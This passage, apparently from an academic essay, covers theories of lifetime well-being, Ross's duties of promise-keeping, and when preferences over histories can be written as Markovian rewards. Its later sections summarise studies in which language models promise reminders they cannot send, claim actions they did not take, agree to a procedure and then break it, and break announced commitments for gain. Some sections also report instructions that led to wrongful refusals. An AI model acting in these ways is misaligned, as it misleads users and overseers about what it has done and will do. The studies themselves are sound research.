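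Hersch and Weltman's view differs from Kauppinen's when something unexpected happens. Suppose two athletes train equally hard with equally good prospects, but a freak accident keeps one out of the championship and the other wins. For Kauppinen, the training contributed positively to the winner's life and negatively to the other athlete's. For Hersch and Weltman, the training was equally good for both, because both could expect it to pay off. The winner also has the benefit of winning. They compare this with finance, where it would be unreasonable to fire a banker for a sound investment that failed through bad luck.

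The comparison supports their view only up to a point. A banker can choose a sound investment and still lose the client's money, and well-being seems more like the client's balance than the banker's competence. Hersch and Weltman accept a similar result in one of Dorsey's examples. Albert, a physicist, dies a year before he would have completed his life's research, and a student he trained completes it for his sake. They can say that this was good for Albert because he could expect it while he was alive. But if some fluke had stopped the student, they would have to say that Albert's life was no worse.

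They also claim to keep moment internalism. In their view, the relation that benefits Val holds between two present facts: that Val is winning now, and that Val has worked in obscurity. They compare this with judging today that a painting is better than one you saw yesterday.

But the fact that Val has worked in obscurity is true in 2005 only because of what happened between 1980 and 2004. If facts like this count as present, then so could the fact that an athlete is going to win next year, and Dorsey's view would be internalist too. Hersch and Weltman say that the past only makes a comparison possible, and that anything else that did so would do just as well. This suggests that an actor with convincing false memories of obscurity could benefit as much as Val. If the work has to have been real, Val's well-being in 2005 depends on earlier years. It seems more accurate to say that Hersch and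 Weltman let momentary well-being depend on the past but not on the actual future. That view still avoids Brown's objection about the insufferable athlete.

### Bookkeeping

We can easily make the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole if we choose them to fit. Velleman explains this with egg rolls. Two egg rolls are worth less than twice as much as one, because the second matters less to someone who already has the first. Suppose one is worth 10 and two are worth 14. The marginal value of the second, which is what it adds to the total, is 4. The marginal values of 10 and 4 add up to 14, but only because we found the 4 by subtracting 10 from 14.

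The same method works for lives. Glasgow's formula, with a weight of 0.25 on gains and losses, values the uphill life at 270 and the downhill life at 230. We can value each life as though it had ended after each stage, then credit each stage with the increase in value it brought.

| Stage | Uphill level | Added to the life | Downhill level | Added to the life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
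| 2 | 30 | 35 | 70 | 65 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| 4 | 70 | 75 | 30 | 25 |
| 5 | 90 | 95 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 250 | 270 | 250 | 230 |

Glasgow rejects additivism, yet the amounts in the "added" columns sum exactly to his totals. They must, whatever formula we use. If V(t) is the value of the life up to stage t, and V(0) is zero, then

[V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(n) − V(n−1)] = V(n)

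We can keep the sum even for Velleman's politician. If winning the election makes his life worth 30 more than winning the lottery does, we can credit the 30 to election day. A reward designer can do something similar by setting the reward at each step to the change in an evaluation of the history so far. We have to add the events one at a time, because crediting each event with everything that would be lost without it can count the same value twice, as with Don's counselling and later care.

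This kind of additivism is compatible with every view about which lives are better, so it cannot support or undermine any of them. Dorsey's proposal is not trivial in this way, because he thinks the values of moments explain the value of the whole life, rather than being worked out backwards from it. But he and Velleman can still agree on the total value of every life, so their dispute makes little difference when the only question is which of two complete lives is better.

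The question of where in a life the value falls has more substance when something depends on the answer. In Bradley's example, a Don who cared only about the future had to leave Betty, because the 5 units that staying would add belonged to the past. But suppose that, as Hersch and Weltman would say, the benefit comes from living the later years in light of the earlier ones. Then the 5 units belong to the future. Don's future with Betty is worth 32 instead of 27, compared with 30 with Megan, so he should stay. His life as a whole is worth the same on both accounts.

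Hersch and Weltman's disagreement with Kauppinen goes further, because the two views can give the same life different totals. They also use this difference to answer the charge that a theory flexible enough to fit every view of well-being is empty. Their atomism rules out any benefit or harm that depends on an unexpected future event, and they acknowledge that many philosophers will reject it for that reason.

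### What a sum requires

Adding well-being also requires that the numbers assigned to it be meaningful. Jacob Nebel examines this requirement in *The Sum of Well-Being* (2023), mainly to find out whether well-being can be added across people. He uses the theory of measurement, which says we can add lengths because laying two rods end to end gives a rod whose length is the sum of theirs. To add well-being, we would need a comparable way of joining the things that have it. One candidate is to join segments of a life one after another.

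Replacing one rod in a row with a longer one always makes the whole row longer, and the order of the rods doesn't affect the total length. These conditions resemble those Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin need for adding up experiences, and a holist can reject them for segments of a life too. Dorsey's view raises a further difficulty, because on his view the value of a year of training can change depending on which years come before and after it, whereas a rod keeps its length when we join it to another. He can still write down a sum, but he cannot find the value of each segment separately and then add them up, as we do with the lengths of rods.

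Temkin's two lives contain the same five levels, so they tie under any scale that gives equal levels equal numbers. Comparing the uphill life with one that stays at 50 requires knowing how large the gaps between levels are. Both lives total 250, but the tie depends on the gap between 10 and 30 being as large as the gap between 70 and 90. If we squared all the levels, which keeps them in the same order, the uphill life would score 16,500 and the flat one 12,500.

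Comparing lives of different lengths also requires a meaningful zero. Five stages at 50 total 250, more than the 240 from six stages at 40. If the zero point were 20 units lower, the levels would be 70 and 60, and the longer life would have the higher total, 360 to 350. An additivist therefore needs to say which level is neither good nor bad for the person before using totals to judge whether extra years make a life better.

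### Doing without momentary well-being

Bramble argues in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* that moments have no well-being to add up. He holds that genuine well-being must matter in itself and give people reasons to act. A newly serviced car may be "doing well", but only metaphorically, because its condition does not matter in itself. Bramble thinks only lifetime well-being matters in this way, and concludes that it is the only kind there is, so strictly speaking nobody has a good day.

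Several of Bramble's arguments are about double counting. A newborn's parent wants the child to have the best possible life, and does not count a happy childhood once as part of that life and again as good for the child at the time. He also points out that a life of eighty years contains 2,522,880,000 seconds. If each second, each pair of seconds and every longer period had its own value in addition to the value of the whole life, most people would have absurdly large amounts of well-being.

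An additivist can agree with all of this. The coins in a jar are each worth something, even though their total is not extra money. Someone worried about double counting could just as well say that only the moments matter in themselves and that lifetime well-being is their total.

Bramble has better evidence in cases where well-being at a time and lifetime well-being seem to conflict. Suppose someone could make their last years much more comfortable by taking a drug they had campaigned against for most of their life. If taking it would make their life as a whole worse, Bramble thinks they should refuse, however great the comfort. In another example, someone giggles at a sitcom they know by heart. Suppose this adds nothing to their life as a whole. Bramble doubts that they had any reason to watch it. An additivist will reject that supposition and say that the giggling made the life very slightly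 better.

Bradley gives several reasons to keep momentary well-being. In 1980, Ronald Reagan asked American voters whether they were better off than four years earlier, and we cannot answer that question with a theory of lifetime well-being alone. Bradley also imagines two societies in which everyone has the same lifetime well-being. In one, people are always equally well off. In the other, on any given day half are thriving and half are miserable, but they take turns. Many people would see an important difference between these societies. Bramble would have to explain it without saying that anyone is worse off than anyone else on a particular day.

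Owen King keeps both kinds of well-being but separates them. Hersch and Weltman discuss his example of Frances, an artist whose paintings deal with poverty. In one possible life, she spends a year researching poverty while her parents support her. In the other, she spends that year poor and unhappy, and the experience shapes her work. Her career afterwards is the same in both. King thinks the harder life is better for her, although she is worse off during that year and no better off at any other time.

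This is a stronger claim than Velleman's. In Velleman's examples, two lives differ in value even though the person is equally well off at every moment of both. In King's examples, raising someone's well-being at one time, without lowering it at any other, can make the life worse. No weighted sum with positive weights allows this, and neither does Fletcher's formula. King concludes that a person's well-being at a time and the goodness of their life are different values, and that people can sometimes have reason to pursue them separately. He compares well-being to the sugar in a cake, which is essential, although adding more does not always make the cake better.

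Hersch and Weltman reply that Frances is better off later in the harder life, because the poverty she went through makes her achievements more valuable. The sum can then favour the harder life. In King's version of the story, however, Frances never looks back on that year, and her later days would feel the same in either life. Someone who thinks that her well-being on those days depends only on how they feel must either agree with King that something other than that well-being makes the harder life better, or deny that the harder life is better.

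## Promises and other claims of the past

People could fully accept atomism about well-being and still think that the past affects what they should do now. On Portmore's view, redeeming a sacrifice benefits the person who made it. A promise, by contrast, gives somebody else a claim, and meeting that claim may be right even if it leaves nobody better off.

### Duties that rest on earlier acts

The British philosopher W. D. Ross, in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), rejects the view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. He thinks people have several kinds of prima facie duty, each a consideration that makes an act a person's duty unless a weightier one opposes it. Three kinds rest on past acts. Duties of fidelity come from a person's promises, duties of reparation from the wrongs they have done, and duties of gratitude from what others have done for them. The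 duty of beneficence doesn't depend on past acts, because it rests only on the fact that someone could be better off.

Ross supposes that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B. He thinks only a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise. He says the same when the 1,001 units would go to A, even though A would then be slightly better off if the promise were broken. But Ross also thinks that someone who has agreed to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the appointment to prevent a serious accident.

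Utilitarians reply that the two acts never have equal side effects. Keeping a promise strengthens general trust by some amount x, and breaking it weakens trust by y, so the comparison is between 1,000 + x and 1,001 − y. Ross answers by raising the benefit to B. If x is 20 and y is 30, keeping the promise is worth 1,020, and breaking it for a benefit of 1,051 is worth 1,021. The utilitarian must then break the promise for a gain of one unit. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it can't affect general trust, but Ross thinks the man should still keep it.

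These examples rely on the reader sharing Ross's convictions, which he treats as the data a moral theory has to fit. A utilitarian could say that people learn to take promises seriously in ordinary life, where trust matters, and carry the attitude over to cases where it doesn't. Ross admits he can't prove otherwise to someone who reconsiders and still disagrees.

If Ross is right, two situations that are the same now can call for different acts because their pasts differ. Suppose Maya has a spare concert ticket, and her friends Ben and Chloe both want it. Chloe would enjoy the concert slightly more. If Maya hasn't promised the ticket to anyone, she should give it to Chloe, but if she promised it to Ben last month, she should give it to him.

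A promise usually leaves traces, such as Maya's memory and Ben's expectations, but the same traces can exist without a promise. Suppose that Maya and Ben seem to remember the promise in both cases, and in one case both are mistaken. Ross thinks that the right act depends on the facts, and that nobody should blame a person for acting reasonably on false beliefs. On his account, Maya owes Ben the ticket as a matter of fidelity only if she made the promise, even though she can't tell which case she is in. In practice, she has to rely on her memory or on a written record.

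### Holdings and outcomes that include their history

Robert Nozick makes a similar point about justice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under a current time-slice principle, the justice of a distribution depends only on who has how much now, while under a historical principle it also depends on how people came to have it. Nozick observes that nobody judges whether a convicted murderer has a fair share of good things without asking what the murderer did.

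In Nozick's best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick argues that if the original distribution was just, the new one is too, because the fans chose to pay. A list of everyone's money would look the same if Chamberlain had stolen 25 cents from each fan. Even a series of such lists would show only the money moving, not whether the fans had agreed. People can accept that this history matters and still reject Nozick's opposition to redistributive taxation. His theory also includes a principle for correcting past injustices, which resembles Ross's duty of reparation.

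The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes a culmination outcome, the final result alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which includes how the result came about. Sen's example is a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. A guest may be delighted if the host leads them to it but unwilling to rush over and take it. The guest ends up in the same chair either way, so only the comprehensive outcomes differ.

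In *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason*, Sen (2000) discusses Arjuna, the warrior in the *Mahabharata* who hesitates to fight a just war in which he would have to kill people he loves. Sen thinks Arjuna can give weight to his own part in the killing and still judge by consequences, because his part is one of the things that would happen. Nozick uses history to limit what people may do in pursuit of good outcomes, whereas Sen counts history as part of the outcomes.

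### Recasting duties as outcomes

Sen's approach suggests a way to turn Ross's duties into goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, act-consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Different rankings give different versions of the theory, so a philosopher can look for one that reproduces a particular duty. If a broken promise counts as −50, then in Ross's example breaking the promise is worth 951 and keeping it 1,000. A benefit of 1,200 to B would still justify breaking it, as Ross would want.

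This ranking goes wrong when breaking one promise would stop other people from breaking theirs. Suppose you have promised to visit a friend in hospital tonight. Two colleagues have made similar promises to their own friends but intend to go to the cinema instead. You could persuade them to keep their promises, but only by missing your own visit. If every broken promise counts as −50, visiting your friend scores −100 and persuading your colleagues scores −50. The ranking therefore favors breaking your promise. Most people would think you owe your friend the visit, and that your colleagues are responsible for their own promises.

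Philosophers call this kind of duty a constraint. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, defines one as a prohibition on a type of act that applies even when the act would prevent two or more other people from each doing something comparable. He argues that act-consequentialism can accommodate constraints if the ranking of outcomes is agent-relative, meaning it can differ from person to person. In your ranking, your own broken promise might count as −50 and each of your colleagues' as −20. Visiting your friend then scores −40 and persuading your colleagues scores −50, so you should make the visit.

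With three colleagues, however, visiting would score −60, so you should miss it. The constraint would hold for any number of colleagues only if your ranking gave their broken promises no weight, or if your own outweighed any number of theirs. A similar problem arises within one person's life. Suppose you could miss tonight's visit to attend a class on organisation, which would prevent you from breaking two promises next year. A ranking that gives all your promises equal weight favours the class. If you should still make the visit, the ranking must also give extra weight to the promise you would break now.

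The ranking now depends on who is choosing and when, so you and your colleagues could agree on every fact about tonight and still rank the outcomes differently. Portmore accepts such agent-relative rankings and combines them with a Kantian theory of value. He argues that the result is more plausible than treating constraints as separate limits on the pursuit of good outcomes.

A ranking of histories may give the right verdict every time but for the wrong reason. Ross says that someone who keeps a promise thinks "much more of the past than of the future". If you promised to visit a friend, you go because you said you would, not to improve the world's record of kept promises. Your friend can also release you by saying there's no need to come, and then you have no promise to keep or break. A defender of the ranking can add a rule for such releases, but the rule makes sense because you made the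 promise to your friend.

A reward designer may care more about an assistant's behaviour than about its reasons, but still has to choose what to reward or penalise. A bonus of 5 for every kept promise would encourage an assistant to make dozens of trivial promises just to keep them. Masny avoids a similar result by not counting conservation as good in itself. A penalty for broken promises would not encourage trivial ones, but the assistant's safest policy would then be to promise nothing, even when a promise would help.

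### One treat and two children

Letting the past affect present choices can be consistent, even if it leads someone to choose differently when they face the same options again. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives an example that shows why. A mother has one treat that she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Benjamin loses the toss. He reminds her that she preferred tossing a coin to giving the treat to Abigail, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

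Her preference for the coin toss conflicts with expected utility theory, at least if the outcomes are just "Abigail gets the treat" and "Benjamin gets the treat". The theory values a gamble at its expected value, so if each outcome is worth 10, the toss is worth 10 and can't be better than choosing. More generally, the theory requires separability, which means that the value of what happens if the coin lands heads must not depend on what would have happened if it had landed tails.

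Benjamin's argument assumes that his mother should choose as if the first toss had never happened. If she did, she would prefer another toss after every result and never hand over the treat. Machina rejects this assumption. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his explanation that the assumption is essentially separability applied to choices over time. People who reject separability therefore have no reason to accept the assumption. The mother can decide before the toss what she will do after each result, and then do it. Don's plan, by contrast, changed after twenty years of marriage because he cared only about the future.

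Some philosophers defend separability with money-pump arguments, which show how a person could lose money through a series of trades that each seem attractive. Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, this person trades it for C, then C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back. Gustafsson holds that such arguments can support every axiom of expected utility theory. But suppose that Machina's mother would pay 1 to toss a coin rather than choose. If she ignores earlier tosses, someone can exploit her by charging her for another toss after every result, whereas she pays only once if she remembers them.

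*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) offers a more general reply. If people value an uncertain prospect in itself, and not only for its possible outcomes, such arguments can't show that their choices are irrational. A fair chance for both children could be such a prospect.

Alternatively, the mother can keep expected utility theory by using Sen's comprehensive outcomes. Suppose that a child getting the treat by winning the only toss is worth 12, getting it by the mother's choice is worth 10, and getting it after she ignores a result is worth 8. Tossing once is then worth 12, which is more than choosing, and tossing again would be worth only 8. But someone could excuse any inconsistency by describing the outcomes finely enough. To prevent this, John Broome treats two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. By this test, outcomes can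 differ in whether a toss was fair, but normally not in whether it took place on a Tuesday.

### The user's promises and the assistant's

Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that she has promised to phone her father on Sunday. On Sunday she asks it to plan a long hike with no phone signal. The promise is hers, and her father can release her from it but the assistant can't. A helpful assistant could mention the call or plan the hike around it, but it has no reason to maximise the number of promises she keeps. If the assistant told her on Monday that it would remind her, it also has a commitment of its own, and she can release the assistant from that commitment.

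Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, define a commitment as having someone who owes an action, someone they owe it to, the action, a condition that triggers it, a period in which to do it, and a condition that cancels it. This definition fits both promises in the example, where the user owes her father a call and the assistant owes the user a reminder. An assistant that recorded only "call on Sunday" could not tell who would have to agree to a change of plan.

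Resolutions are different because the user makes them to herself and can usually drop them. An assistant can also prompt people to make them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a randomised trial of an AI agent that asked people to reflect and commit to plans. Decisions the agent asked for averaged 4.31 on a measure of certainty, and unprompted decisions averaged 4.35. When the agent asked a second time, 55% of exchanges ended in a commitment. Participants revised an earlier position in only 115 of 6,491 turns. These figures describe how people worded their plans, and someone who states a plan firmly because an assistant kept asking may have little reason to stick to it later.

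Whether a language model can owe anyone anything is debatable. But a user who expects a promised reminder may not set an alarm, so the promise can do harm whether or not it creates a duty.

### Promises that a model cannot keep

A chat assistant that runs only when the user writes can't send a reminder tomorrow. Tang and colleagues tested whether models promise to do so anyway. They wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as reminders, and gave them to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do, they failed in 45.9% of their replies. In 37.2% they promised something impossible, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't. The failure rate was 4.4% for the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also the judge.

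The judging model was too strict with the smaller models. When Tang and colleagues excluded every type of case in which human annotators had disagreed with it about a failure, the 45.9% figure fell to 31.5%. They also tested three remedies: stating what the system could do after its reply, explicitly instructing it not to promise anything it hadn't scheduled, and having the model rewrite replies that an automatic checker had flagged.

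| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduling tool | Change in wrongful refusals with a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Add instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

The explicit instructions led models to refuse to set reminders that they could have set, a drawback also expected from penalizing broken promises. Rewriting avoided most of these refusals, but it removed the false promise from the reply without setting the reminder.

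### Promises that a model breaks or forgets

Models can also break promises that they are able to keep. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked six models, all fairly old by then, to open 50 files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and then batch-processed the files every time. None of the six models followed the instruction in any of their 60 sessions with the standard wording. But when Shin added "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time, although GPT-4o still never did.

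Shin's conclusion that this gap is inevitable when training rewards only a model's text is too strong. A reward that ignores actions gives the same score whether the model keeps a promise or breaks it, so it favours neither. The models also complied 97% of the time when Shin asked them to record a reason for each decision. A better-supported finding is that text alone is poor evidence of a kept promise. Nine people read the models' replies without seeing their actions, and the majority failed to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. A reward model that reads only the final reply has the same limitation.

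Other commitments require an assistant to remember to act days later. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, put eight models through a simulated week of 80 steps, with 81 tasks to carry out at the right time, such as taking medication at 21:00. Some tasks changed or were cancelled along the way. The score counts both missed tasks and actions taken at the wrong time:

2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + wrong actions + missed tasks)

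The models did best when they could choose whether to receive regular prompts to check for new information. The eight models averaged 65.1% in this set-up, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1%. Tasks announced on one day and due on another were harder. There were only seven of these, giving the eight models 56 attempts in each set-up. They completed 28 with optional prompts, 25 with no help and 21 when they kept a written to-do list. These differences are too small to show that lists do harm, but a list clearly did not solve the problem. Automatic prompts every 30 minutes helped with tasks that had changed, but the models then took 489 wrong actions, compared with 178 when the prompts were optional.

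*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a newer method that compares stored intentions with the current situation and decides whether to act, find out more or wait. The method outperformed existing memory methods on two benchmarks while limiting unnecessary interventions.

Models also have trouble staying consistent over a long conversation. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested six models on interactive stories based on 100 films, in which the model had to respect established facts and commitments for up to 100 turns. GPT-5.2 lasted longest, averaging about 33 turns. It contradicted a commitment in 24% of its stories, and Kimi-K2.5 in 54%. These were commitments within a story, so the results are only indirect evidence about promises to users.

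### Promises that cost something to keep

In other experiments, models could gain by breaking their word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-round games. In one game, diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 units of enjoyment and costs 2, and an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each gains 3. If one of them announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, that diner gains 6.8 and the others gain 1.8 each.

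Across all six games, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. This is weak evidence about promises in Ross's sense, because the researchers assigned the announcements and told each model to maximise its payout. The models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by breaking an announcement without making the group worse off, but only 38.4% of the opportunities to gain at the group's expense. A utilitarian might approve of many of the harmless deviations, but Ross would still count them as broken promises if the announcements were promises at all.

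A later study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let groups of five models make their own announcements over ten rounds. The results depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game that rewarded everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but it broke them 61.9% of the time in a game where someone had to volunteer. In the restaurant game, it broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, after seeing the first round's results.

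GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick broke nearly all their announcements in the restaurant game, with opposite effects. The GPT-5.2 diners announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00 each. The Llama diners did the reverse and earned 2.99 each. The two groups look almost the same if we count only broken announcements, and their earnings alone would not show that either group had broken any.

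## When a preference over histories can be written as step-by-step rewards

A designer who wants an assistant to keep its promises has a preference over histories, because whether an act keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. Bowling and colleagues showed that Markovian rewards can express a preference over histories exactly when it meets five conditions. Four are standard assumptions about rational choice under uncertainty, and preferences for earned success and kept promises violate the fifth.

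### Comparing uncertain histories

In this framework, a step is one observation together with the action the system takes, and a history is a finite series of steps. Designers can rarely guarantee a particular history, so their preferences have to cover lotteries, which give each of several histories some probability. The first four conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. For any lotteries A, B and C:

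1. Completeness: the designer prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as the same toss between B and C, however the coin is weighted.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

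Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with food. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.

Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when some function u assigns every history a number and the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected u. The axioms don't restrict how u values the shape of a life. For example, u could follow Glasgow's formula, which gives the uphill life 270 and the downhill life 230, or Kauppinen's Narrative Calculus.

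People can still reject the axioms. Someone who thinks Andy's steady career and Crystal's varied life cannot be compared rejects completeness. The mother in Machina's example, who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets the treat, violates independence if outcomes are described only by who gets it.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues call their new axiom temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery in which step t happens first and A follows. The axiom requires that each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for every A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two gambles:

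- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

If γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses. Each offers an even chance of A or B and an even chance of going through t first. They differ only in whether t would delay A or B, and the designer must not mind which. For any value of γ(t), we can restate the axiom in terms of u:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

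An earlier step can therefore weaken all the designer's preferences about what comes next in the same proportion, or remove them, but it cannot reverse them.

The Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h, with the empty history worth 0. The proof is short. Let B be the empty history and let r(t) be the value of step t alone. The equation for the axiom then becomes u(t·A) − r(t) = γ(t)u(A), which is the formula in the theorem. In the other direction, if the formula holds, r(t) cancels when we subtract u(t·B) from u(t·A), which leaves the axiom.

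For three steps, the formula gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), a discounted total in which the discount factor can vary with what happens. The designer's preferences determine the discount factors and, up to a choice of unit, the rewards.

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had already derived nearly the same formula from a simpler axiom, memorylessness, which requires that a shared beginning never changes which of two continuations is better. They show that if the designer ranks all lotteries over continuations the same way with and without t in front, the two sets of values can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The formula therefore needs only a reward, which moves the zero point, and a multiplier, which changes the unit. Their multiplier can be any positive number, including the factor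 above 1 that favoured Temkin's uphill life. They also describe two stronger conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Value of a history |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | A shared beginning never changes which continuation is better | Rewards with a multiplier at each step |
| Additivity | It never changes how much better that continuation is either | Plain sum of rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | Value of the last state minus value of the first |

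Chess meets the last condition, because only the result counts. Gymnastics doesn't, because the judges score the whole routine.

### Preferring improvement can satisfy the axioms

A preference for rising over falling sequences does not by itself rule out Markovian rewards. If a bad period has a reward of 10 and a good period has a reward of 90, and the discount factor γ is 1 after the bad period and 0.1 after the good one, then the rising sequence is worth 10 + 1 × 90 = 100 and the falling sequence is worth 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 91.

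Rising: 10 + 1 × 90 = 100

Falling: 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 91

The rising pair scores higher, although each reward depends only on its own period. But a good period devalues everything that follows it. Two good periods in a row score 99, so a person with the rising pair would be slightly worse off if the first period had been good too. A life of only periods worth 90 scores less than 100, however long it lasts, while eleven periods worth 10 score 110. On these numbers, the parents who moved to Underwhelming Town to make their child's early years worse did the right thing.

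Gentler discounts avoid the worst of this. If the discount factors after Temkin's five levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 are 1, 0.99, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.9, the uphill life scores about 238 and the downhill life about 228. Raising the first stage of the uphill life to 90 then increases its score to about 295. But an endless life at 90 scores only 900, which is less than the 910 for a life of 91 stages at 10.

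Discounts of this kind also make preferences about order too rigid. For two neighbouring events a and b, having a first is better when

r(a) × [1 − γ(b)] > r(b) × [1 − γ(a)]

This condition involves nothing else in the history. Real preferences are more flexible, as Loewenstein and Prelec found with museum visitors. Most of them preferred a French dinner on the third Saturday to one on the first, but not when both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth. The first four Saturdays contain the same events in both plans, so their discount factors multiply to the same number, and the lobster dinner adds the same amount to each plan's value. Letting the discount vary with the event therefore can't explain the change.

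Whether a view about the shape of a life satisfies the fifth axiom also depends on what a step includes. If a step includes only the current level of well-being, Glasgow's formula fails the axiom. With a weight of 0.25, the sequence (10, 90) scores 120 and (90, 40) scores 117.5. Adding a stage worth 10 to the start of each changes the scores to 130 and 147.5, which reverses the ranking.

But Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define a step as a state, an action and the next state. If the states are levels of well-being, the reward can depend on the change in level, and Glasgow's formula becomes a plain sum. Slote's weights on later goods need only the person's age at each step, and Fletcher's formula needs only a marker for the last stage. These views about order need a little more information at each step, but not the whole history.

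### Earned success and kept promises cannot

Relations between particular events are harder to express. Suppose that winning an election and winning the lottery are equally good on their own, each worth 20, and that each year of campaigning has a reward of −2 and a discount factor of 1. After five years of campaigning, either win brings the politician's total to 10. Other numbers would also give a tie, because the difference between the two wins starts at 0 and each year of campaigning only multiplies it by a discount factor. Markovian rewards therefore can't express Velleman's view that the election win is better than the lottery win after years of campaigning.

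If the designer made every election win worth 50, a person who won office by a fluke, without campaigning, would also receive the full 50, like Dorsey's passer-by who happens to win the Heisman Trophy.

Promises conflict with the axiom more sharply, because they can reverse a preference. Maya should give her spare ticket to Chloe if she has made no promise, but to Ben if she promised it to him. The promise is a step in the history, and no discount factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. Markovian rewards can handle the case only if something in the present, such as a written note, shows that Maya made the promise.

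### Rewards that read the whole history

The first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on earlier steps. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for step t after history h as the change it makes to the value of the history:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Suppose the campaign alone is worth −10, the campaign followed by an election win is worth 40, and the campaign followed by a lottery win is worth 10. After the campaign, the reward for the election win is then 40 − (−10) = 50, and the reward for the lottery win is 10 − (−10) = 20. An election win without a campaign still gets a reward of 20. The rewards always add up to the value of the whole history, for the same reason that Velleman's marginal values do. For the campaign and election win, the sum is −10 + 50 = 40.

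The drawback is that the reward may have to depend on everything that has happened. If exactly one of ten events occurs each day, a 30-day month has 10³⁰ possible histories. Bowling and colleagues point out that both a system with limited memory and computing power and an outside observer may be unable to calculate such a reward.

Kauppinen and Dorsey also keep a sum by letting the value of each part depend on what happens at other times. But on their views, winning an election makes the earlier years of campaigning more valuable. Under r(t; h), the campaign stays at −10 and the whole improvement is counted on election day, which is closer to Hersch and Weltman's view.

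A designer who waits until the end of the history can divide the credit differently, such as 20 for the campaign and 20 for the win. The total is still 40, so the ranking of complete histories stays the same. These numbers don't have to measure how well the politician was doing at the time. Brown's objection that a player's later disgrace can't change how well he was doing when he won therefore doesn't apply to rewards.

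### Behaviour that one reward cannot single out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from behaviour rather than axioms. A designer who wants a learning system to carry out a task might specify a set of acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. Abel and colleagues proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

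The main example has two states and two actions. Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state and doesn't mind which action he takes in which state. For action 1 followed by action 2 to beat action 1 twice, action 2 must have the higher reward in the second state. But for action 2 followed by action 1 to beat action 2 twice, action 1 must have the higher reward in that same state. No choice of rewards can meet both conditions.

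Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction but must then keep to it. Someone who would be equally happy as a doctor or a lawyer, but wants to stick with whichever they start, has a similar preference. Bowling and colleagues show that the two-state example violates the fifth axiom.

In another kind of counterexample, Alice accepts one policy and rejects another, although they differ only in what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case from the start because the two policies produce identical histories. Alice might still care how Bob would behave in an emergency that never happens.

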